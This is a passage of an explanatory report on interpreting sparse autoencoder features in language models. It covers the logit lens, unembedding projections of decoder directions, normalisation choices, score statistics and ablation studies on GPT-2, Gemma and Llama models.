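# Naming what sparse features do in language models: unembedding readouts, gradient attribution and automated labels

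## What are a feature, a logit and the unembedding matrix?

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. To compute these probabilities, the model produces long lists of intermediate numbers, and interpretability is the study of what those numbers do. Much recent work in the field concerns sparse features, which are directions in the model's internal activity that a second network picks out. Researchers try to name each feature in ordinary words, such as "Arabic script" or "refusal". The meaning of such a name depends on how the model gets from text to prediction.

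### From a token to a probability

The model first splits its text into tokens, words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary has 50,257 tokens in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still use because it is easy to study, and 128,256 in Llama-3.1-8B, a larger and later model. Both are transformers, like nearly all current language models, and keep one vector (a list of numbers) for each token position. That vector has 768 entries in GPT-2 small and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026, *VASAE*).

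Take the prompt "The cat sat on the" and its last position. The vector there begins as the embedding of the token "the", a row that the model looks up in a table. It then passes through the layers, 12 in GPT-2 small and 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions, and an MLP block (for "multi-layer perceptron"), which computes on the one position alone. Neither block replaces the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back:

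h_new = h_old + attention output + MLP output

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the embedding plus the output of every layer so far. The stream does no processing of its own, but layers communicate through it. What layer 3 writes is still there at layer 10 unless a layer in between writes its negative. The paper also points out that rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that touches it, would not change the model's behaviour. So there is no reason to expect the 417th entry of the stream to mean anything by itself. If the stream has meaningful parts, they are directions that researchers have to find.

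After the last layer the model rescales the vector, a step called the final normalisation, and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, W_U. This matrix holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary, as long as the stream itself. The product of a token's vector u_t with the normalised stream is that token's score, or logit:

logit(t) = u_t · norm(h_final)

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products, so the logit is large when the stream points the same way as u_t. Finally, the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. Raising the middle logit by 1 changes them to about 47%, 47% and 6%. Raising all three logits by 1 changes nothing, because the probabilities depend only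 on the differences between logits. Saying that a component "promotes" a token is therefore always a claim about that token relative to others.

GPT-2 small uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. Llama-3.1-8B uses separate matrices, so a direction that resembles a token's input embedding does not necessarily raise that token's logit.

The stream is a sum and each logit is a dot product with that sum, so each logit splits into one contribution for everything that any layer added, provided the scale of the final normalisation is held fixed. This split measures only the direct effect of an addition. For example, an addition at layer 5 has a direct effect because the stream carries it to W_U. It also has an indirect effect, because layers 6 onward take it as input and write something different as a result. Attention carries such changes to later positions too, so a small change at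 one position can alter the predictions at every later one. The method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) relies on this.

### Why neurons are hard to name, and what replaces them

Unlike the stream, an MLP block has natural units, its neurons, each of which computes a single number. Neurons are hard to name, though, because a single one can respond to several unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small one-layer transformer that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

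The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more properties of text than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the effect in tiny networks that had to represent, for example, five properties in two dimensions. When all the properties were present most of the time, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each property was usually absent, it represented more of them, at angles that were no longer right angles. This causes interference, since the presence of one property now looks like faint traces of others, but the interference is minor if properties seldom occur together. A high-dimensional space has room for very many almost perpendicular directions, and a neuron that lies partly along several of them will respond to several unrelated things.

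The paper studied toy networks and is cautious about applying the result to real ones. Superposition may not be the only cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues considered one neuron and four mutually exclusive contexts, each with its own correct next token. The average prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for only one context and about 0.7 if it fires for two. Training to predict text would therefore favour the polysemantic neuron here, even without superposition.

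A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to recover the directions. It is a separate network which researchers train on vectors recorded from the model, with the model itself left unchanged. Write x for such a vector, from the residual stream or some other site. The SAE computes

z = σ(W_enc x + b)

and then rebuilds x from the result:

x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m + b_dec + error

Each entry zᵢ is the activation of one feature. Row i of W_enc is the feature's encoder direction, and the activation depends on how far x points along it. The feature adds its decoder direction, dᵢ, to the reconstruction in proportion to its activation. The terms b and b_dec are constant offsets. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) describes the encoder as reading from the stream and the decoder as writing into it, and treats a feature as the pair because the two directions can carry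 different information.

The function σ sets most activations to zero. Some versions zero everything negative, some keep only the k largest values, and some apply a separate threshold to each feature. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction, usually with a penalty on the number of active features or the size of their activations. Bricken and colleagues turned 512 neurons into 4,096 features in the dictionary they studied most closely. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, includes SAEs with about 16,000 to a million features and training targets of 10 to 150 active at a time. McDougall and colleagues call the units "latents" to distinguish them from the concepts that the model is supposed to contain. That distinction is sensible, but "feature" remains the common term, so this report uses it to mean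 a unit of an SAE, whether or not the unit matches a concept.

There is some evidence that features are easier to interpret than neurons. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* reports that a human evaluator who did not know which units were which scored features as much more interpretable. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found a smaller gap using transcoders, close relatives of SAEs that approximate the output of an MLP block as a sparse sum of feature vectors (*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, 2024). In Gemma 3 4B, the strongest activations of neurons were about as interpretable as those of transcoder features, but neurons were less interpretable when the test drew examples from their whole range of activation. The claim that neurons are polysemantic therefore holds best for their weaker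 activations. In the later layers of several models, around half or more of all transcoder activations came from features that closely matched a single neuron.

The error term deserves more attention than it usually gets, because no feature's name describes it. The standard measure of it is the share of the variance in x that the reconstruction explains, which can make an SAE look much better than it is. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the variance. But a few enormous values put 99.9% of that variance along one direction, which is easy to reconstruct. The SAEs missed 33% of the variance outside that direction, where most of the content presumably lies. Across the models tested, their standard SAEs missed between 12% and 33% of this remaining variance.

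Another test is to replace x with its reconstruction, run the rest of the model, and measure how much worse it predicts text. This measure can disagree with variance explained. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) allowed more features to be active in SAEs for Qwen3-1.7B. The variance explained barely changed, but the model's predictions generally recovered better.

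Training also doesn't settle on one set of features. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on the same model from different random starting points and looked for matching decoder directions. Across five models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 features that mattered most to the model's predictions had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features picked at random. They traced the excess to the dominant direction, which each run rebuilds from a different handful of features. When they removed that direction from the SAE's input, 73% to 99.5% of the top 50 recurred, but the rate across the whole dictionary stayed between 44% and 68%. A name therefore describes a feature of one particular SAE, and applying it to the model requires further evidence.

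### Gradients, ablation and steering

The reconstruction objective does not refer to the model's output, so an SAE could in principle find patterns in the activity that no later layer uses. A feature's effect on the output therefore has to be measured separately.

The measurement that needs the least compute is a gradient, which is the change in one quantity per small change in another. If a feature has activation 4, and the gradient of the logit for " said" with respect to that activation is 0.3, then raising the activation to 4.1 should raise the logit by about 0.03. Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, write the gradient for all tokens at once, leaving out normalisation, as the product of the feature's decoder direction, a matrix that describes how the later layers pass on a small change, and the unembedding matrix. The middle matrix includes both direct and indirect effects.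 A single backward pass gives the gradients for every feature. However, a gradient is the slope at only one point. In the example, it predicts that removing the feature, which reduces its activation from 4 to zero, would lower the logit for " said" by 1.2, but this prediction fails if the later layers don't respond linearly.

Ablation checks this directly. One sets zᵢ to 0, which subtracts zᵢdᵢ from the stream, then runs the remaining layers and compares the logits. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, compare the SAE's reconstruction without the feature to the reconstruction with it. If they had used the original x as the baseline, the difference would also have included the reconstruction error.

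A large effect from removing a feature doesn't prove that the feature has a meaningful role. In Delisle and Tan's SAEs, the features that jointly reconstruct the dominant direction also have components in other directions, which cancel one another. Removing one feature disrupts this cancellation. In the four models where they measured the effects of the two components separately, deleting only the feature's component in other directions reproduced 88% to 100% of the harm from removing the whole feature.

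Steering means raising a feature by hand, often far above its usual level, and watching the output. He et al. steered Qwen3 models toward refusing requests, including harmless ones, and counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry". Steering shows what a feature can make a model do, which may differ from what the feature does at its usual level.

### Three questions that a name may answer

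A feature's name may describe what activates the feature, what the feature changes in the output, or what concept the model uses it for. The common naming methods differ in which of these they describe. A label that another language model writes from activating texts describes what activates the feature. The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix W_U to the feature's decoder direction to list the tokens the feature promotes, which estimates part of what the feature changes in the output. Neither method gives direct evidence about what concept the model uses the feature for.

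The texts that activate a feature and the tokens it promotes can suggest very different names for it. Suppose a feature activates on opening quotation marks, in both novels and news stories, and the tokens it promotes most are " said", " asked" and " whispered". Someone reading the texts would call it "opening quotation mark", while someone reading the list of tokens would call it "speech verbs". But the word after an opening quotation mark is the first word of the quotation, which is hardly ever " said". If " said" has a probability of 1 in 10,000 there and the feature raises its logit by 2, the probability becomes about 7 in 10,000, and no reader of the output would notice the change.

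Later layers might use the feature in one of two ways. They might retrieve it from the opening mark once the quotation has ended and make " said" more likely there, in which case the feature represents something like "speech that needs a speaker". Or they might use it to track that a quotation is still open and needs a closing mark, in which case it resembles speech verbs only because quotations and speech verbs occur together in text. The activating examples and the token list would look the same in both cases. Ablating the feature at the opening mark and examining later positions could distinguish them. In the first case, " said" would become less likely after the quotation, and in the second, the closing mark would become less likely. Scare quotes offer another test. If the feature is just as active on the so-called "expert" in a sentence where nobody is speaking, that is evidence against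 the speech interpretation.

Some researchers define an interpretable feature as one for which the answers agree. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) counts a feature as interpretable only if it activates reliably on a human concept and manipulating it changes that same concept in the output. The invented feature would fail that standard under either of its obvious names. The Arabic-script feature of Bricken and colleagues comes close to meeting it. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active and 98% of those on which its activation was above 5. The tokens it promoted were mostly Arabic characters and fragments of them. Ablating the feature hurt the model's predictions of Arabic text, and holding it at its maximum after a row of numerals changed the continuation in keeping with its name. But the model had only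 one layer, so the features' effects on the logits were nearly linear, and Bricken and colleagues say they picked this example because it was easy to analyse.

In deeper models, a feature may have no fixed effect to name. Hoang and colleagues ablated features halfway through the 26-layer Gemma-2-2B and compared the resulting logit changes across many contexts. Few features pushed the output in one consistent direction. Features tied to stored facts, such as which country a city is in, more often had effects with some common structure, though usually spread over several directions. Features involved in copying a word from earlier in the prompt had mostly scattered effects, as expected, because the copied word differs each time. A good name for such a feature could be "copies what came next last time", which would not appear in any list of tokens.

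## How is a feature's list of promoted tokens computed?

The method began as a way to read a model's whole state partway through its computation. In *interpreting GPT* (2020), the blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens, which converts GPT-2's residual stream after each of its 48 layers to logits, skipping the remaining layers. The earliest layers often gave nonsense, and later ones gave plausible guesses that the rest of the network refined. For example, after "We train GPT-3, an aut", the lens first gave "oreceptor" and in later layers gave the correct continuation, "oregressive".

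A model could rotate the stream at every layer and still make exactly the same predictions, but the lens would then return gibberish. nostalgebraist suggested two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't do this. First, each layer adds to the stream, so leaving the coordinates alone is easy to learn. Second, weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours many small changes over a few big ones. The lens still misses some information. In one prompt, GPT-2 correctly predicted a repeat of the word "plasma" from an earlier sentence, but the lens showed the word at that position only in the last few layers, even though the model had kept it available all along.

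### From whole activations to single directions

The stream and its readout change with context, but a neuron's output weights are a fixed vector, which the MLP block adds to the stream in proportion to the neuron's activation. Later in 2020, in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues multiplied these vectors by the unembedding matrix in a 16-layer model. They then compared each vector's top token with the token that followed the text that activated the neuron most. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, but in the upper layers they matched up to 3.5% of the time, compared with the 0.0004% expected by chance. The method treats every layer as using the same coordinates as the final layer, an assumption the paper calls naive.

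In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) asked whether people could make sense of such lists. Graduate students looked for patterns in the top 30 tokens for each of 120 randomly chosen vectors from GPT-2 small. One list included "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "sushi". Overall, 37% of the tokens fitted a pattern shared by at least four tokens in the same list, compared with 16% for random vectors with the same mean and spread. So the lists contain information, but people also find some patterns in noise.

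An SAE feature's decoder direction plays the same part as a neuron's output vector, so the method was easy to extend to features. The token list for the Arabic-script feature came from essentially this multiplication, in a one-layer model. Bloom and Lin (2024), in *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, studied features from layer 8 of the 12-layer GPT-2 small. They pointed out that anyone who reads token lists for features in a deeper model is already using the logit lens.

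### The projection

Suppose feature i has activation zᵢ and decoder direction dᵢ, and let r stand for everything else in the stream. Leaving out the final normalisation for now, the logit of token t is

u_t · (r + zᵢdᵢ) = u_t · r + zᵢ(u_t · dᵢ)

The last term is the feature's direct contribution to the token and excludes its indirect effects. The score u_t · dᵢ depends only on weights, so one multiplication of W_U by dᵢ gives the scores of the whole vocabulary, without running the model on any text. The tokens with the highest scores are the feature's promoted tokens. (If the SAE reads neuron activations instead of the stream, dᵢ has to pass through the MLP block's output matrix first.)

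The activation zᵢ varies with the context, but within a context it multiplies every token's score by the same number. The order of the scores therefore stays the same, so one list serves every context. This requires the activation to be positive, as it is for the usual kinds of SAE. Geva and colleagues noted that a neuron in GPT-2 can have a negative activation, which reverses its list.

Take a model with a two-dimensional stream and three tokens, whose unembedding vectors are

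u_cat = (1, 0), u_dog = (0.8, 0.6), u_the = (0, 1)

A feature with d = (1, 0) gives "cat" a score of 1, "dog" 0.8 and "the" 0. If the three tokens start out equally likely, at 33% each, an activation of 1 changes their probabilities to about 46%, 37% and 17%. An activation of 10 changes them to 88%, 12% and almost nothing. "Dog" is second on the promoted list, but the stronger activation makes it much less likely than it was without the feature, because "cat" gains more. The list has the same order in every context, but whether a token on it becomes more probable depends on the context.

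The formula also treats features in layer 2 and the last layer alike, though their lists may not be equally informative. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) selected 540 features in Llama 3.2 1B that were active mostly in a single language. Features from shallow layers tended to promote generic tokens, often English or from a mixture of languages, while those from deep layers increasingly promoted tokens of the feature's own language. Andrylie and colleagues interpret this as information becoming more language-specific with depth. But they had selected the shallow features for being specific to one language too, so the generic lists may only mean that these features affect the output through later layers, or that the lens works poorly on early layers. Similarly, *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025)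 reports that frequent tokens dominate the readouts of whole activations in early layers.

### Choices that change the list

Two people can project the same feature through the same model and get different lists, mostly because of how they treat the final normalisation. In GPT-2 this is a LayerNorm:

norm(h) = γ ⊙ (h − mean(h)) / σ(h) + β

It subtracts the average of the vector's entries from each entry and divides by their standard deviation, σ. It then multiplies each entry by a learned gain, γ (⊙ means entry by entry), and adds a learned offset, β. If σ keeps the value it has in some context, the feature's direct contribution to token t becomes

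(zᵢ / σ) × u_t · (γ ⊙ (dᵢ − mean(dᵢ)))

The offset doesn't affect the list, because the model adds it whatever the feature does. Dividing by σ, which depends on the context, changes the size of the feature's contributions but not their order. The gain and the subtraction of the mean can both change the order. In the small example, a feature with d = (2, 1) gives "dog" 2.2 and "cat" 2. With a gain of 1 on the first entry and 0.25 on the second, "dog" falls to 1.75 and "cat", still at 2, ranks first.

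*Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (Oh, Ahn and Yu, 2026) follows this recipe for neurons, centring the vector, multiplying it by the gain and then unembedding it. Others build the gain into the unembedding matrix beforehand, which they call folding. The interpretability library TransformerLens has functions for this, described in the documentation of its *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*. Folding does not change the result, but it is easy to apply the gain twice by mistake. A tutorial for Tuned Lens, another package, switches folding off because the package already applies the final normalisation itself. Llama models use a different normalisation, RMSNorm, which neither subtracts the mean nor adds an offset, so the vector should not be centred for these models. TransformerLens has settings to skip that step.

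Another approach is to normalise the feature's direction by itself, as if it were the whole stream. This makes sense for nostalgebraist's readouts, which start from the whole stream. For a single direction, σ comes from the feature itself, so a barely active feature gets the same scores as a strongly active one. If the calculation includes the offset, it also attributes to the feature something the model would have added anyway. Geva and colleagues compared the top 30 tokens with and without this step for every such vector in GPT-2, and found an average overlap of 64.5%. They concluded that the same concepts appear either way. That seems fair for the theme of a list, but it gives little reassurance about any particular token in a top ten.

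Holding σ fixed can also hide an effect completely. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, found a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 medium whose weights were among the largest in the model, but whose token scores varied less than those of any other neuron. Judged by its token list alone, the neuron does almost nothing. When they fixed its activation at high values, σ rose sharply, which shrank all the logits and made the model less certain, while the order of the tokens hardly changed. No list of tokens could describe this effect on the model's confidence.

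Centring the unembedding matrix, which is separate from centring the feature's direction, means subtracting the average of all the tokens' vectors from each one. This shifts all of a feature's scores by the same amount. Their order and the model's probabilities stay the same, but the scores' signs can change. In the example with d = (1, 0), the average score is 0.6, so centring turns 1, 0.8 and 0 into 0.4, 0.2 and −0.6. The centred scores are more informative because the original score of zero for "the" looks neutral, even though the token's probability fell by half when the feature had an activation of 1. TransformerLens centres the matrix by default largely for this reason, so that something that only adds a constant to every logit doesn't look important.

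A token with a long unembedding vector can score highly on many features. If u_dog were twice as long, at (1.6, 1.2), "dog" would score 1.6 on the feature d = (1, 0) and overtake "cat". For some of their statistics, Gurnee and colleagues used the cosine, which ignores length and would still give "dog" 0.8. The cosine is useful for comparing directions, but the model's logits do depend on length. Oh and colleagues removed up to eight of the strongest directions of the unembedding matrix before reading the scores. One group of neurons had promoted unusually common tokens, and removing more directions narrowed the difference between that group and other neurons. A list full of common words may therefore reflect the matrix as well as the feature.

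The most suppressed tokens, at the bottom of the list, often make no sense. Bloom and Lin give feature 6649 as a typical case, where the promoted tokens suggest statistics but the suppressed ones have no visible theme. Gurnee and colleagues did find neurons that lower the logits of a coherent set of tokens, such as years, but these neurons are active far more often when the next token is a year. They suggest that such a neuron responds when a year is plausible but uncertain, and helps to calibrate the prediction. Someone who saw only the suppressed tokens might wrongly conclude that the neuron marks contexts where years don't belong.

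### Using all the scores

A top-ten list leaves out nearly all the scores that the projection computes. This mattered for Bloom and Lin's feature 4467, whose role was not obvious from its dashboard, a page that shows the feature's top tokens and some activating texts. GPT-2 has separate tokens for many words with and without a leading space, since a space usually marks the start of a new word. Bloom and Lin plotted the scores of the whole vocabulary in two groups, tokens that begin with a space and tokens that don't. The groups separated clearly, and the tokens without a leading space scored higher.

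About 17,000 of GPT-2's tokens have no leading space. If a feature promotes all of them, its top ten are the ones that happen to score slightly higher than the rest, and a reader would look for a theme among ten words that are listed together because they lack a leading space.

Bloom and Lin summarised each feature's scores with three statistics to find such cases without plotting every feature. The standard deviation measures the spread of the scores. Skewness is the average cubed distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations, and is positive when the longer tail is on the promoted side. Kurtosis is calculated the same way but with fourth powers instead of cubes. It is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when a few tokens lie very far from the rest.

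Idealised features show what these numbers pick up. If a feature raised 50 of GPT-2's tokens equally and left the others alone, its scores would have a skewness of about 32 and a kurtosis of about 1,000. If it raised all the tokens without a leading space equally, the figures would be about 0.7 and 1.5. Real scores are noisier, but the contrast remains. Gurnee and colleagues had already used these statistics to sort neurons, and Bloom and Lin proposed similar classes for features:

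| Class | Distribution of scores | Tokens affected |
|---|---|---|
| Local context | High kurtosis, low standard deviation | A few specific tokens, such as closing brackets or quotation marks |
| Prediction | High skewness, moderate standard deviation | Sets such as digits, words in capitals or one form of verb |
| Partition | High standard deviation, some positive skewness, low kurtosis | Much of the vocabulary, split by leading space or capital letter |
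| Suppression | Negative skewness, low kurtosis | Sets that the feature makes less likely |

Bloom and Lin set no exact thresholds for these classes and did not count how many features belong to each. They were also unsure whether suppression features are distinct from partition features. The classes don't exactly match the classes for neurons, since Gurnee and colleagues' suppression neurons have high kurtosis.

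These statistics describe the shape of the distribution but don't show which tokens are in its tail. For that, Bloom and Lin borrowed a test that biologists use to check whether a known group of genes is unusually active in a sample. One chooses a set of tokens in advance and goes down the feature's ranking from the top, keeping a running total that rises at each token in the set and falls at each token outside it. In a simple version, the steps are sized so that the total ends at zero, and the enrichment score is the total's value when it is furthest from zero. With the ranking "cat", "dog", "the" and the set {cat, dog}, the total goes 0.5, 1, 0, so the score is 1, the maximum. With the set {dog, the}, it goes −1, −0.5, 0, so the score is −1, a sign that the feature suppresses the set.

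They ran the test on the 5,000 features with the highest skewness. Based on the top-ten list in its dashboard, feature 89 seemed to promote two-letter tokens in capitals with a leading space, but the test suggested that it promoted capitalised tokens in general. The feature's activity on real text supported the broader reading, because it improved predictions before many kinds of all-capitals token.

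Other results depended heavily on the sets. Feature 5382 scored highest on verbs ending in "-ing", and the clearest exceptions were " Viking", "Ring" and "String", which the software that built the set had mislabelled as verbs. Feature 18006 appeared to promote both past participles and past-tense verbs, but many English words are both, so the test couldn't separate the two sets. Bloom and Lin also skipped the usual significance calculation. Their scores are useful for finding features to inspect, but no cut-off exists above which a score confirms a label.

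The test can also only find sets that somebody thought to try. Feature 2896 stood out for promoting common boys' names over girls' names, but male names were only the closest set available. They were not its most promoted tokens, and it also promoted titles such as "Mr". Its most suppressed tokens were strongly associated with women, and it seemed to be active mostly on punctuation after words like "he" and "his".

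Feature 18206 promotes girls' names and is also often active on them, especially on the second half of a name that GPT-2 splits in two, such as "ole" in "Carole". GPT-2 embeds and unembeds tokens with the same matrix, so a direction that encodes "the current word is a girl's name" can give high scores to girls' names even if another is unlikely to come next.

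## How many features does the token list describe?

Feature 18206 at least has a readable token list, and Liu and Deng tried to count how many features do. They found a coherent list for 24.0% of features in Gemma-2-2B, 25.6% in Gemma-2-9B and 20.8% in Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over layers. These figures depend heavily on what counts as coherent, and a feature without a readable list may still be important in the model.

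### Two projections and three tests

Liu and Deng compute two lists for each feature. The first is the list of promoted tokens, for which they normalise each decoder direction by itself. The second uses the feature's encoder direction, eᵢ, and the model's embedding matrix, W_E. If w_t is the row for token t, the scores are

promoted score(t) = u_t · norm(dᵢ)

input score(t) = w_t · eᵢ

A high input score suggests that the feature activates when the model reads token t.

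A list counts as coherent if it passes three tests. The spelling test compares every pair of tokens in the top ten. For each pair, it counts the single-character edits needed to turn one token into the other, divides by the length of the longer token, and subtracts the result from 1. It then averages these scores. "Trust" and "trust" score 0.8, while "Cold" and "ice" score 0, so the test favours variants of one word over words with related meanings. The embedding test partly compensates by averaging the cosine similarity between the same ten tokens' embeddings.

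The entropy test checks whether a few tokens dominate. It applies a softmax to the top 100 scores and computes −Σ p ln p, which is 0 if one token has all the probability and about 4.605 if all 100 are equally likely. Entropy depends on the scale of the scores. For example, three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0 have an entropy of 0.83, but dividing the scores by 100 raises it to 1.10, the maximum for three tokens, without changing their order.

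This matters for the input lists because Liu and Deng don't normalise the encoder direction. Their entropy cutoffs for these lists are between 4.598 and 4.605, so a list can pass with almost perfectly flat scores. The entropy test therefore can't show that a feature singles out a few input tokens.

### What "a quarter" depends on

None of the three measures has a natural gap between good lists and bad ones. Liu and Deng therefore set each measure's cutoff for promoted lists at its median in one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model, and applied that cutoff to every layer. They also tried looser and stricter percentiles.

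| Promoted lists | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer that sets the cutoffs | 16 | 27 | 20 |
| Minimum spelling similarity | 0.157 | 0.195 | 0.154 |
| Minimum embedding similarity | 0.292 | 0.332 | 0.092 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.61 | 0.55 | 2.91 |
| Lists that pass all three | 24.0% | 25.6% | 20.8% |
| With cutoffs loosened to the 25th percentile | 50.4% | 50.5% | 33.4% |
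| With cutoffs tightened to the 75th percentile | 9.9% | 10.0% | 6.9% |

At the layer that sets the cutoffs, half of the features pass each test by construction. If the tests were independent, one in eight would pass all three, and if they always agreed, half would. A result of about a quarter therefore comes partly from how the cutoffs are set. The entropy cutoff also differs between models. An entropy of 0.55 corresponds to 1.7 equally likely tokens, while Llama's cutoff of 2.91 corresponds to about 18. The similar totals therefore don't show that the models have similar shares of readable features.

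As a check, Liu and Deng showed the top five tokens of thousands of features to another language model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, and asked whether they expressed one coherent meaning. For promoted lists, its answers matched the test results about 91% of the time, but the sample excluded borderline features, which passed only one or two of the three tests. In Gemma-2-9B, Llama also rated about 14% of the lists that had failed every test as coherent, so the tests probably miss some readable lists.

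The pattern across layers is more robust than the total. In the Gemma models, coherent promoted lists are common in the first layers, rarer in the middle and common again near the end. In Llama, they are almost absent from the early layers but rise to over 50% in the last. Moving the cutoffs anywhere between the 25th and 75th percentiles barely changed the ranking of layers by pass rate (the rank correlation with the original stayed above 0.95).

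### Why Gemma and Llama differ

Gemma has tied embeddings, so W_E and W_U are the same matrix, as in GPT-2. In the early layers, the stream still resembles the embedding of the current token, so a feature that detects a token there is likely to have a decoder direction close to that token's embedding. Its list then contains that token, much as feature 18206 promotes the girls' names it is active on. Lists at the early end of the U therefore tend to contain the current token, while those at the late end tend to contain the token the model is about to predict.

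Llama-3.1-8B has untied embeddings, so its input lists and promoted lists come from different matrices. Its input lists are often coherent in the first layers but rarely after the first third of the model, while its promoted lists follow the opposite pattern. In Gemma, coherence follows a similar U shape across layers for both kinds of list, as expected, since they share a matrix and each feature's encoder and decoder directions are fairly similar.

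*Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) measured how different the input and output embedding matrices become when a model learns them separately. In an untied version of OLMo-1B, the cosine between a token's input vector and its output vector averaged 0.012, so reading an input direction through W_U in such a model should reveal almost nothing. Even with the best linear map from one space to the other, the similarity was only 0.57.

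They also found that the shared matrix of a tied OLMo-1B resembled the untied model's output matrix (0.72 after fitting) more than its input matrix (0.53). They attribute this to the training signal from the output dominating early on. The two OLMo versions were trained on somewhat different data, but in GPT-Neo and Pythia, another tied and untied pair, the tied matrix was also closer to the output matrix.

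The Qwen3 models up to 4B also tie their embeddings, while larger Qwen3 models, OLMo 2 and DeepSeek-V3 don't. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama 3.2 among the tied models, so untied embeddings can't explain the generic lists that Andrylie and colleagues found in the shallow layers of Llama 3.2 1B.

GPT-2 small provides direct evidence that the token lists of early-layer features can describe the current token. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for features that activate almost exclusively on one word and its variants. They found 364, 331 of them in the first layer. For 89% of such features, the most promoted token was the one that activated the feature most. Since a word seldom follows itself, these lists are better read as descriptions of the input than as predictions of the next token.

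Tying is the most likely reason for the different depth profiles, but Liu and Deng's comparison doesn't separate its effect from other differences between the SAEs. The Gemma and Llama SAEs come from different groups, and Llama's have twice as many features and encoder and decoder directions that are less similar to each other. Running the same analysis on tied and untied versions of one model would be a better test.

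### Does removing a feature affect the token it promotes?

Liu and Deng checked the promoted lists by ablation at eight layers each of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. From each layer, they took up to 100 features with coherent lists. For each feature, they ran the model on the text that most activates it, removed the feature where it was most active, and measured the change in the logit of its top promoted token. For comparison, they removed a feature that had failed all three tests, was active at the same position and had a decoder direction of similar length. The feature with the coherent list caused the larger change in 88% to 100% of pairs. Its median effect was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the comparison features.

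The comparison is uneven. Ablation subtracts zᵢdᵢ, and Liu and Deng matched the length of dᵢ but not the activation zᵢ. The feature with a coherent list is removed where it peaks in the text that activates it most strongly, while the comparison feature just happens to be active there, perhaps weakly. The measured token also comes from the first feature's list, so there is little reason to expect the comparison feature to affect it. Removing the comparison features hardly changed the model's predictions for any token, either because features without coherent lists have little effect on the next token or because the experiment subtracted much smaller vectors for them.

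The sizes also don't show direction, so a feature that lowered the logit of its "promoted" token would count as a success. Cho and colleagues checked the sign of the effect for a narrower group of features, those whose decoder direction points mainly at a single token's embedding. They averaged the signed change in the token's logit over every position where the feature was active, and used features with similar average activations for comparison. In 178 of 208 combinations of model, SAE and layer, removing the feature lowered the token's logit significantly more than removing the comparison features did, so the sign is usually right, at least for these features.

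The effects were much smaller, however. Both studies used Gemma Scope SAEs on Gemma-2-9B:

| Layer | Liu and Deng: median size of change on the strongest text | Their comparison features | Cho and colleagues: mean signed change over all active positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.02 | −0.009 |
| 20 | 0.82 | 0.04 | −0.21 |
| 30 | 2.13 | 0.05 | −0.29 |
| 40 | 7.13 | 0.03 | −0.40 |

If the other logits stay the same, lowering a token's logit by 7.13 divides its odds by about 1,200, and lowering it by 0.40 divides them by 1.5. The choice of text doesn't explain the whole gap, because the studies also chose features differently and averaging signed changes lets rises and falls cancel. But we clearly learn little about a feature's usual effect from an experiment on the text that activates it most strongly. Across six models, removing a feature tied to a content noun changed that noun's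 logit by more than 0.1 in only 13% of cases, compared with 58% for numbers.

The size of the effect also depends on the SAE. In layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, two SAEs each had a feature for the token "al", as in "et al." Removing one feature lowered the token's logit by 0.38, and removing the other lowered it by 2.72.

### Features that steer attention

Some features that fail the tests still act directly on the output. A feature that promotes every token without a leading space, like the one Bloom and Lin described, would probably fail all three tests because its top ten tokens have nothing else in common. Other features may work mainly through attention.

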